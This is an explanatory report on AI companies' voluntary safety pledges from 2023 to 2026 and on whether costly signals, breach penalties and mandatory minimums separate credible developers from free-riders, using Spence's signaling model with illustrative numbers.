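# Credible safety commitments by AI developers, and whether mandatory minimums keep them from being diluted

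## What AI developers promise, and why outsiders doubt it

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers of the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, let outsiders examine their work and, in some cases, hold a model back when its safeguards fall short. In this report, a pledge is a developer's public promise about its own future conduct. Few pledges carry a legal penalty, so a pledge's value to others depends on whether the developer will keep it when doing so means losing money or a lead over a rival.

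Outsiders find developers' safety promises hard to judge. A developer knows what its unpublished tests found, how well its safeguards work, and what its executives would do if a competitor released a stronger model. Customers, job applicants, rivals and governments see little of this. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the company that creates a model is often also the main assessor of its safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weak points of AI governance, adds that developers do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. Government review does not always help the public either. The United States has a voluntary federal process for reviewing frontier models (the most capable at a given time), but its terms were still confidential when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group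 Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked President Trump to publish them.

Outside researchers also struggle to check whether companies keep their pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. But a company earned a point only where the researchers found documentation, so a zero could mean that it had done nothing or that it had done the work without publishing evidence of it. Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish details of how they secure model weights, the learned numbers that a thief must copy to steal a model. Scores could also be too high, because the evidence came only from the companies and a flattering document would have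 counted in their favour.

AI developers have reasons to exaggerate their commitment to safety. A reputation for care can attract customers and recruits, ease the pressure for regulation and persuade rivals to hold back, while a promise demands almost nothing of a company on the day it is made. A credible developer is one that would keep a pledge even when doing so became a burden. A free-rider benefits from a pledge, its own or the industry's, without accepting the burden. Until keeping the pledge becomes a burden, both can publish identical promises. "Credible" here refers to what a company would do, not to its reputation, so the public can be wrong about which developers are credible.

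Real companies don't fit neatly into either type. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

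### Kinds of pledge and their audiences

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and limits on training or release. Anthropic released its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published their own frameworks around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and Google DeepMind updated its existing one.

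The people most likely to read such documents closely are technical staff, prospective recruits and government specialists. The best account of the reward for responsible practices concerns recruits, and it comes from an interested party. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect on customers and the media. Mowshowitz questions the mechanism because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice the company is proud of, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

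Governments have brokered joint pledges, in which several companies make the same promises. The first large one for AI came in July 2023, when seven companies made commitments on testing, security and public reporting, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Part of that list is headed "Earning the Public's Trust", so the public is one audience for the promises. Lawmakers are another, and they can reward companies with lighter regulation.

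Signatories have received more of that reward under some administrations than others. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action", with an executive order already in preparation. Under President Trump the bargain looks better for the companies. In September 2026 six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of internal controls and audits, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the country would stick to self-regulation. The accord may not have caused that outcome, because Trump had already warned that strict rules could slow American progress, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes.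 The accord could also help sales. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its measures should give customers, companies and the public more confidence in advanced AI.

Some developers pledge not to build AI for particular uses. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against Project Maven, its work for the US military. Wildeford describes the pledge as a response to those protests, which suggests that it was aimed first at Google's own employees, to keep them from leaving.

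Promises of outside access most directly address the doubts of people who do not trust a company's reports about itself. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Amodei also hopes rivals will show restraint. He calls the general strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a practice is workable and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to match it. He notes that the White House accord later that month advocated "similar steps" across the industry. The steps are only partly similar, since an external auditor who checks whether controls work need not have anything like an employee's access.

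### Opt-outs and dilution

A shared pledge creates a temptation that a solo pledge does not, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation while others do the work. An opt-out is any way of escaping a shared pledge, and it takes four forms.

A company can decline to join. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord, which has six signatories. That doesn't necessarily mean they refused, since a government decides whom to invite.

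A company can sign a commitment and then use an escape clause, a condition in the text that releases it from the duty. Limits on scope can have the same effect. The July 2023 commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments did not cover. Wang and colleagues record that the White House changed the wording that September to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The change brought in companies behind the frontier, but it still left out any new release less powerful than the same company's strongest model.

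A signatory can also do less than it promised. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley AI safety summit in England in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for this testing. If the report is right, they were late, but that doesn't prove they never meant to comply.

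Finally, a company can withdraw from a commitment. In 2025 Google dropped its commitment to refuse weapons and surveillance work, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change may have had merit, but he objects that a company can leave a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, for any reason, with few immediate consequences. Google made its commitment alone, but voluntary joint pledges are no harder to leave.

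When members escape in these ways, they also hurt the members who keep the pledge. A shared pledge is diluted when some signatories do not live up to it, so that observers learn less from seeing that a company has signed. If a customer knows that all six signatories of an accord hire a demanding auditor, the customer can be sure that any company on the list has hired one. If only three of the six do so, and nobody outside can tell which three, the customer knows only that there is an even chance that any given signatory has hired one, and the companies that paid for a real audit get no credit for it.

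### Pledges, forecasts, laws and results

A developer that fails to do what it pledged has broken its word, whereas one that only forecast its conduct was mistaken. Official language often blurs the two. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the AI accord's signatories had "committed" to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. It said only that they "will aim" to hold a board committee review of compliance by the same date, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The second statement is closer to a forecast, and a company that missed the date could say that it had aimed to meet it.

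The same deadlines show how easily a pledge can be mistaken for a law. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding". The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls them official deadlines under a "nonbinding accord". Semafor's description fits better, since LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. A law applies even to companies that never agreed to it, and breaking it has consequences. The two overlap a little, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that a widely kept voluntary practice can become a standard in lawsuits this way.

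A mandatory floor is a legal minimum of safety conduct that binds every covered developer; the European Union's AI Act already imposes such duties. People inside and outside the industry want more than voluntary pledges. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to be stricter. According to InfoCom, he argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed a joint pledge that companies made in Seoul in 2024, but said in Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's proposals with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

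Keeping a pledge does not guarantee safety. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research to improve its successors. Its chief executive, Amodei, proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic could keep to its own plan and still fall far below the standard he recommends for everyone. Mowshowitz goes further and considers even the "top" of Anthropic's race "woefully inadequate". A kept pledge may also have changed nothing. Wang and colleagues could not establish from public information whether the 2023 signatories had acted differently than they would have without signing.

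### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Eight more companies sign, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir; Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- November 2023: Four developers agree at Bletchley to testing before release.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later lists further signatories.
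- July 2024: Apple joins the White House commitments.
- January 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI; the companies' commitments remain.
- February 2025: Meta, xAI and others publish frameworks around the Paris summit; Google drops its refusal of weapons and surveillance work.
- February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate, according to Semafor.
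- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the executive order behind the voluntary federal review of frontier models.
- September 2026: Anthropic commits itself to embedded evaluators.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord, which adds no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
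- October 2026: The White House task force on AI adopts its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes five principles for legislation and says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.
- 3 December 2026: The task force and the accord's signatories set deadlines for auditors, internal teams and board review.
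- 4 December 2026: LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others have signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, whose binding force is unclear.

AI companies have signed a growing number of safety pledges, but a signature alone does not show which companies would bear the cost of keeping one. Will credible developers make pledges that free-riders find too expensive to copy? Does a shared pledge stay credible when some members are weak, or do those members lower what observers can infer about everyone who signed? Does a legal minimum help by forcing the worst performers to do something, or hurt by making it harder to see who would have done more voluntarily?

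## How a costly pledge can tell credible developers from imitators

A free-rider will copy a credible developer's pledge whenever the reputation gained is worth more than the cost of copying. The economist Michael Spence worked out when copying stops being worthwhile in the job market, where applicants know their own ability and employers do not. His *Job Market Signaling* (1973) treats hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because an employer has to set a wage before learning what the worker can do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded Spence a share of the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, credits him in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) with showing that informed people may have reason to take observable and costly actions to convey what they know.

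In Spence's example, the costly action is education. Less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, but an employer can see only their schooling. Each unit of schooling costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 1/2, counting effort and strain (Spence's "psychic" costs) as well as money. Schooling makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least y* units produce 2 and the rest produce 1, and sets wages to match. Reaching y* then raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less able worker y*, which isn't worthwhile if y* is above 1, and a more able worker y*/2, which is worthwhile if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, and the new hires' output confirms the employer's original belief.

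The sorting works because schooling costs less for the people the employer wants to hire. Spence calls this a critical assumption. Without it, everyone facing the same wages would buy the same amount of schooling, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

### The same model with AI developers

To apply the model to AI developers, let B be what a developer gains, such as extra customers and recruits or lighter regulation, when outsiders believe it is a credible developer rather than a free-rider. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that governments and competitors would also benefit from believable evidence of safe conduct, but B excludes those benefits.

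The pledge takes the place of schooling. Its strictness, s, is how much it demands of the developer that keeps it. Each unit of strictness costs a credible developer c_C and a free-rider c_O, with c_O the larger. If outsiders believe every developer that makes the pledge and treat all others as free-riders, a free-rider that pledges ends up with B − c_O·s. It stays out once that falls to zero, which happens at s = B/c_O. A credible developer ends up with B − c_C·s and will pledge as long as s is no higher than B/c_C. The pledge therefore tells them apart when

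B/c_O ≤ s ≤ B/c_C.

Economists call this outcome separation, because credible developers and free-riders choose differently and observers can tell them apart. A pledge in this range is a costly signal, which is informative because a free-rider would lose more by making it than it would gain.

If B = 100, c_C = 2 and c_O = 5, separation requires a strictness between 100/5 = 20 and 100/2 = 50. The table shows what each developer's net payoff would be at different levels of strictness if outsiders believed anyone who pledged.

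| Strictness (s) | Credible developer nets | Free-rider nets | Who pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 | 50 | Both |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | Credible developers only |
| 30 | 40 | −50 | Credible developers only |
| 50 | 0 | −150 | Credible developers only |
| 60 | −20 | −200 | Nobody |

At s = 10 a free-rider would pay 50 for a reputation worth 100, so it imitates. At s = 20 it would pay exactly what it gained. Assume that a free-rider with nothing to gain stays out; a pledge slightly above 20 would remove the tie. The credible developer pays 40 at that level and keeps 60. (At s = 50 it only breaks even, and the table assumes that it still pledges.)

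The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured B or either cost for a real company. But they show that a pledge must be stricter when being believed is worth more. If being believed were worth 200 instead of 100, separation would start at 40, and a pledge of 30, which used to keep free-riders out, would attract them. Patell and Guest (2026) describe an extreme case of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government might expect to gain so much from that power that it would accept almost any sacrifice to appear restrained in the meantime.

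The arithmetic also assumes that developers bear the cost of their pledges. In Spence's model, workers get their schooling before anyone hires them. But a developer can promise a pause today and break the promise when the pause is due, so imitation costs less than the formula implies.

### Pooling, and which outcome to expect

Economists call it pooling when credible developers and free-riders make the same choice, so observers can't use that choice to tell them apart. The first row of the table cannot last, because once free-riders join a pledge of strictness 10, outsiders have no reason to treat its signatories as credible. If half of all developers are credible and outsiders discount the pledge accordingly, signing is worth 50 instead of 100. A credible developer then nets 30 and a free-rider breaks even. Both may keep signing, because a developer that refused would look like a free-rider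 and get nothing.

Pooling can also happen at a strictness of almost zero, where every company publishes principles that cost it nothing to honour. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes what scholars call ethics-washing, in which a company uses ethics to help its reputation while product plans and release schedules shape its real decisions. Such a company will readily match a rival's statement of values. If half of developers are credible, a free pledge that everyone makes leaves each of them with 50.

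Credible developers are not always better off when they separate. At s = 20 they net 60, more than the 50 they would get without separating. But if 80% of developers were credible, each would get 80 from a pledge that cost nothing, and having to prove itself would leave a credible developer 20 worse off. Spence found that the same could happen to his able workers. Autor (2016) concludes in his lecture notes on the paper that a free market can produce too much information, since conveying it may cost more than it is worth to society. This applies only partly to AI, because schooling adds nothing to output in Spence's example, whereas a developer that tests its models harder may prevent an accident. The public could therefore want a pledge of strictness 40 even though 20 would be enough to identify the credible developers.

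Spence points out that his model has infinitely many equilibria, situations in which everyone's beliefs prove correct and nobody gains by acting differently, so the model by itself doesn't determine which pledge developers will settle on. Suppose customers think that only a pledge of 40 shows good faith. Credible developers make that pledge and net 20, free-riders don't, and customers never find out that a pledge of 20 would have worked just as well. A custom of pledging 25 or 35 could persist in the same way.

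Economists rule out some equilibria with refinements, which test whether an equilibrium rests on reasonable beliefs. The best known is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. It applies to pledges that nobody expected. If a free-rider would lose by making such a pledge even when everyone believed it, but a credible developer would gain, observers should conclude that a credible developer made it. Suppose the custom is to pledge 40 and a developer pledges 25 instead. A free-rider would lose 25 by copying that pledge even if everyone believed it, so observers should believe it, and the credible developer would net 50 instead of 20. The same reasoning rules out every custom above 20.

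A costly pledge can also break up a pool, where credible developers and free-riders make the same pledge. Suppose half of developers are credible and everyone gets 50 from a free pledge. One developer then pledges 15. A free-rider would net at best 25 by doing this, less than it already has, while a credible developer would net 70, so observers should believe the pledge. But developers that don't match it now look like free-riders and get nothing. Even 25 then becomes attractive to free-riders, and they begin to copy the pledge. Credible developers have to raise their pledge to 20 to prevent this. The lowest level that keeps imitators out is known as the Riley outcome. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) defines it in the same way, as the level at which imitation brings no net gain.

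This reasoning is demanding for customers and officials, who must work out what a hypothetical free-rider would have gained from a pledge they have never seen. It also leads to an odd result when most developers are credible. With 80% credible, a pledge of 5 is enough to break the pool, and the scramble that follows takes credible developers from 80 to 60. In 1993, George Mailath and colleagues proposed a different test that can favour the pool in such cases.

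Easy imitation can also preserve pooling, in which strong and weak senders give the same signal. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* studies people who prove their ability by producing high-quality work and can pay for AI to help them. At some prices, the less able sender uses AI while the able one still works by hand, which shrinks the able sender's advantage in producing the slightly better work that would have stood out. Pooling can then survive even D1, a stricter test than the intuitive criterion. Published safety frameworks are open to the same problem, since AI can help a developer with weak safeguards write a polished document about them.

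Making a signal easier to send can hurt honest senders too. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) analyzes a game in which a professor writes a recommendation letter and an employer decides whether to consider it. AI assistance cuts the professor's cost of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. Because the professor cannot promise not to use it, the probability that the employer considers the letter falls from two in three to one in six, and the professor ends up worse off. The game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the employer ignores every letter, so the professor never writes a strong one. Similarly, if the public stopped paying attention to safety pledges, AI developers would have no reason to make expensive ones.

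### Does restraint cost credible developers less?

The results above depend on c_C being smaller than c_O. If both developers had a cost of 4 per unit, both would pledge at any strictness below 100/4 = 25 and neither would pledge above it. At exactly 25 both would break even and have no reason to choose differently from each other, so no level of strictness separates developers with equal costs. If c_C were 4 and c_O were 5, a strictness between 20 and 25 would separate them, but the credible developer would keep only 20 at the least strict separating pledge, instead of 60. In general it keeps B(1 − c_C/c_O), so its reward for proving itself shrinks as the two costs converge.

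One reason to expect a difference is that some people at AI companies care about the harm their products might do. Spence counts psychic costs as well as monetary ones, so his account can include this concern. Two developers that delay a release by a month may lose the same revenue, but the delay is a smaller overall loss for the one whose managers would have worried about releasing early. Time horizons can also differ. A serious accident years from now would hurt a company that plans to sell AI for decades more than one trying to raise money this spring, so the patient company gains more from caution today.

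Employees could make credible developers easier to distinguish from imitators if people who joined a company for its safety practices would leave if it abandoned them. Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruits suggests they would, though Mowshowitz doubts that the recruits' stated reasons for joining are sincere.

Customers are a less certain source of difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain and assumes that accidents hurt the businesses that build on an AI model, while the company that provides the model faces neither liability nor direct damage to its reputation. Where this assumption holds, the businesses have a strong reason to want a safe model, but an unsafe one hurts the provider only by reducing what they will pay. Their willingness to pay for safety raises B for every developer they believe. It lowers c_C only if credible developers already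 have more cautious customers, who would wait for a delayed product instead of switching to a rival.

Reimbursing developers for a pledge can destroy its value as a signal. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) examines certificates for providers that keep people able to take over from AI, including a scheme in which providers show their quality by how much compensation they pledge. Once clients pay a price that covers the compensation, pledging a little more no longer distinguishes good providers from bad ones. By the same logic, a government that reimbursed AI developers for every day of a promised pause would make the pause easier to afford but much less informative about which developers are credible.

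The most serious doubt about the premise is that restraint may be easiest for developers that are rich or well placed, whatever their values. A company with large reserves can survive a two-month delay that would bankrupt a start-up, and a technical leader may still be ahead after the delay. A lagging company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous capability gives up nothing by promising not to release models that have it. Suppose pledging brings a benefit of 100, but each unit of strictness reduces the payoff by 2 for a rich free-rider and by 5 for a struggling credible developer. At s = 30, the free-rider would gain 40 by pledging and the credible developer would lose 50. Only the free-rider pledges, so an observer who took the pledge as a sign of good faith would misjudge both developers.

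Delaying a release is not always easier for leading companies, because a company with more customers loses more sales for each week it waits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that customers or the fear of regulation may make safety profitable to some degree, but argues that fierce competition can distort the balance of costs and benefits. Two closely matched rivals may both find a delay very expensive, however much they care about safety. A pledge is therefore most revealing when observers compare companies in similar positions, such as two leaders with comparable revenue, and least revealing when a wealthy company makes it and a poor one does not.

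A signal can also be informative about one quality but not another. Spence notes that schooling may cost less for workers who are good at some kinds of work, but not for those who are good at others. Similarly, a developer that accepts long delays for cyber testing may have shown that it takes misuse by hackers seriously without showing how it treats biological risks.

Even a correct reading of a developer's pledge can go out of date. In the standard theory a sender's type never changes, but Patell and Guest point out that governments replace their decision-makers and that people's aims shift, especially as great power comes within reach. Companies change their leaders and investors too, and the new ones may find it hard to keep a pledge that was easy for the founders.

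### Claude's delay and GPT-4's system card

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI developers. Helen Toner, one of its authors, was then on OpenAI's board. The products it discusses were replaced long ago. *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down, and describes four kinds. "Tying hands" means making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs come at the outset, as when a developer builds a large testing facility. Installment costs come later, as when a developer accepts continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with money spent on making models easier to interpret.

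The case study compares what OpenAI and Anthropic did around the launch of their chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. With GPT-4 it published a system card, which described the model's risks and the company's tests. The authors counted the work behind the card and the embarrassment of publicising the model's faults as costs. But they thought the launch of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors, overshadowed the card's message about safety. Anthropic held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The authors classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost and inferred that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged.

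A delay has an advantage over a promise as evidence because the company has already given up whatever it would have earned in the meantime. Outsiders could only guess how much that was for Anthropic. It might have waited because Claude was not ready, because it lacked the computing power to serve the public, or because it wanted to see how people used a rival's chatbot first. A free-rider would also have waited for any of these reasons. The delay may have reflected a commitment to safety, but it cannot show this on its own. CSET cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments.

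Later events make it harder to infer Anthropic's character from the delay. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum alleges in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The critic says that Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models, which it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If that is accurate, the delay may have been sincere but still a poor guide to what the company would do two years later.

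In April 2026, Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model, which it had decided not to release to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers' models caught up. The card gave outsiders a stated reason for the restriction and considerable evidence for judging it.

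Even so, some observers were unimpressed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes a gibe about dropping a bomb on people and selling them a shelter for $100m. It also quotes the pseudonymous commentator roon, who joked that Anthropic's main problem was too much demand and that it had to do odd things to "shake off" the excess. Neither remark is evidence of Anthropic's motives, but roon's is a reason to check whether the company was short of computing power, because a company that is already short loses little revenue by keeping one more model off the market.

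### Signals that are hard to fake

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock (2023) considers formal pledges along with any other visible act, statement or omission from which others might judge whether an AI developer's work is good for society. Rosenstock's central question is how hard it is to send such a signal without the conduct it is supposed to reflect. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how any company behaved.

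Rosenstock gives the example of a Thomson's gazelle that jumps high when it sees a predator, showing an agility that a slow gazelle would struggle to fake. Another example is poisonous frogs, which warn off predators with bright colours. Harmless frogs can have bright colours too, and the more of them there are, the less reliable the warning is. A statement of AI principles resembles the frogs' colouring, since any company can publish one. Letting outside experts test a model for several weeks is closer to the gazelle's jump, at least if the testers are free to report what they find. Rosenstock argues that cost can substitute for difficulty of faking, so a signal that is easy to fake can still work if it is costly enough to send. But very costly signals may be incompatible with competitive success. In the numerical model, even credible developers stop pledging when the cost exceeds 50.

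A signal can mislead without containing a false statement. A company can publicise good results on one test and leave out poor results on a related one, and Rosenstock observes that people usually regard this as normal business. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) similarly notes that companies can choose what to include in model cards, the short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. It also points out that makers of healthy food tend to disclose nutritional facts voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often do not. Shoppers can learn something from a missing label if they know what it should have contained, but an AI company's customers often don't know what the company should have disclosed.

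Rewarding a signal can make it less reliable. Rosenstock invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If governments start to favour companies that publish a certain kind of safety evaluation, free-riders will look for the cheapest way to produce one. In the model, this lowers their cost, c_O. If c_O drops from 5 to 4, the smallest pledge that separates credible developers from free-riders rises from 20 to 25, and the credible developer's gain falls from 60 to 50. If c_O drops to 2, both types face the same cost and a pledge can no longer tell them apart.

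Rosenstock doubts that asking how to make commitments credible is the right approach. Outsiders may lack the power to demand commitments from AI companies, and may struggle to judge whether a company has met a complicated one. Rosenstock suggests also looking for evidence of trustworthiness in a company's wider conduct.

The few leading AI developers release models year after year in front of the same customers and governments, whereas Spence assumed that his job applicants entered the market too rarely to build a reputation. An earlier model by Rosenstock and the philosopher Cailin O'Connor shows why repetition helps. Its players can apologise after letting a partner down, and costly or hard-to-fake apologies allow cooperation to evolve despite the threat of insincere ones. But this works only if players meet the same partners often enough, and if some are willing at the start to accept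 an apology that might be false.

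## What makes a promise about future conduct binding

Unlike schooling in Spence's model, a pledge to pause requires almost no sacrifice from a developer until the pause falls due. By then the company has benefited from being believed, and it can still refuse to stop. For such a pledge to work as a signal, outsiders need a reason to expect the developer to keep it. Under a strict test used by game theorists, which Patell and Guest trace to the economist Reinhard Selten, a commitment is credible if keeping it would be the rational choice when it falls due. Patell and Guest acknowledge that in practice people may believe a promise that fails this test.

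### Giving up the freedom to change one's mind

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its vow to fight believable because it can no longer retreat. An AI developer could do something similar by giving an outside body one of two digital keys needed to release a model. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees when a government takes them, because they make the feared action difficult or impossible. A safety framework does not have this effect if the company's own board can rewrite it.

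Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a sincere promise can fail. A plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government tries to keep people from building houses on a flood plain by convincing them that it will never pay for dams there. Once houses are standing, however, protecting them is the better policy, and people who foresee this build anyway. Similarly, a developer may sincerely plan to pause when a model reaches a dangerous capability. But by then the company has already paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be weeks behind, so pausing may no longer seem the best choice.

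Two of the costly signals on CSET's list, sunk costs and tied hands, come from the political scientist James Fearon (1997). A sender bears a sunk cost whatever it does next, but tying its hands hurts it only if it backs down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters make its security promises easier to keep, but the money spent on them is a sunk cost, gone whether or not Anthropic keeps those promises. A company ties its hands when it announces a date for an outside audit and invites the press to ask about the audit.

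A tied-hands commitment is binding only if somebody is willing to punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. A developer's customers and shareholders might be just as forgiving about a promise to the public if breaking it brought them a better product sooner.

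Oliver Williamson, another economist, studied commercial partners who hand over something valuable that they will lose if they cheat, which he called a hostage. An AI company could place $1 billion in escrow and forfeit it to a charity if an independent panel found that it had released a model without the promised tests. A gift doesn't create the same incentive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a contribution of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund among the sacrifices that Amodei cites. That is a sunk cost, because Anthropic's later behavior doesn't change how much stock it gives up.

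### How large the penalty must be

Let p be the probability that events test the pledge, d the probability that outsiders detect a breach, and F the breach penalty, meaning the developer's financial, legal or reputational loss if they do. As before, being believed is worth B = 100, and each unit of strictness reduces a credible developer's payoff by 2 and a free-rider's by 5. The developer gains B when it signs and incurs losses only if the pledge is tested.

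A free-rider facing the test takes the cheaper of two courses. It can keep the pledge at a cost of c_O·s, or break it and lose d·F on average. It therefore stays away from the pledge only if

p·min(c_O·s, d·F) ≥ B.

Suppose p = 0.5, d = 0.4 and F = 200. The expected loss from breaking the pledge is 0.4 × 200 = 80 when the test comes, or 0.5 × 80 = 40 at the time of signing. The free-rider signs and expects to net at least 60, whether the strictness is 30 or 3,000.

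Deterring a free-rider from signing takes both a larger penalty and a reasonably strict pledge. If the pledge falls due, the free-rider must lose at least 200 on average by breaking it, so F must be at least 500. It must also lose at least 200 by keeping the pledge, so s must be at least 40; otherwise it would sign and do what it promised. With F = 500, a credible developer loses 200 on average by breaking the pledge and 2s by keeping it, so it would also break the pledge if s were above 100. The pledge therefore separates the two developers when s is between 40 and 100. Both limits are double the earlier ones of 20 and 50 because the pledge has only an even chance of falling due.

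| Breach penalty (F) | Expected cost of signing and breaking | What a free-rider that breaks nets | Strictness above which even a credible developer breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 350 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 500 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | −100 | 200 |

(With a penalty of 1,000 a credible developer would keep a pledge of strictness 150, but it wouldn't sign one, because the expected cost of keeping it would exceed 100.)

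Stricter pledges cannot replace enforcement, and without it they can lead developers that would have kept a weaker pledge to break the stricter one. At F = 200, a credible developer keeps a pledge of strictness 30, because keeping it costs 60 and breaking it costs 80. If critics persuade the industry to double the strictness to 60, keeping the pledge costs 120, so the credible developer breaks it too, and the change deters no free-riders.

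A clean record offers limited reassurance in the meantime. If half of 100 signatories of the pledge of strictness 30 are free-riders, then on average 25 free-riders face a test and break their word, and outsiders catch 10 of them. Of the 90 signatories with no known breach, 50 are credible, so a clean record raises the probability that a signatory is credible only from 50% to 56%.

The formula also omits a company's option to withdraw the pledge openly before breaking it. How much a pledge binds depends on whichever way out loses the company least. Suppose withdrawing loses a company 60 in goodwill. A free-rider then expects to lose at most 30 by signing, even if the penalty for a breach is 500 or 5,000, and a credible developer will withdraw from any pledge stricter than 30.

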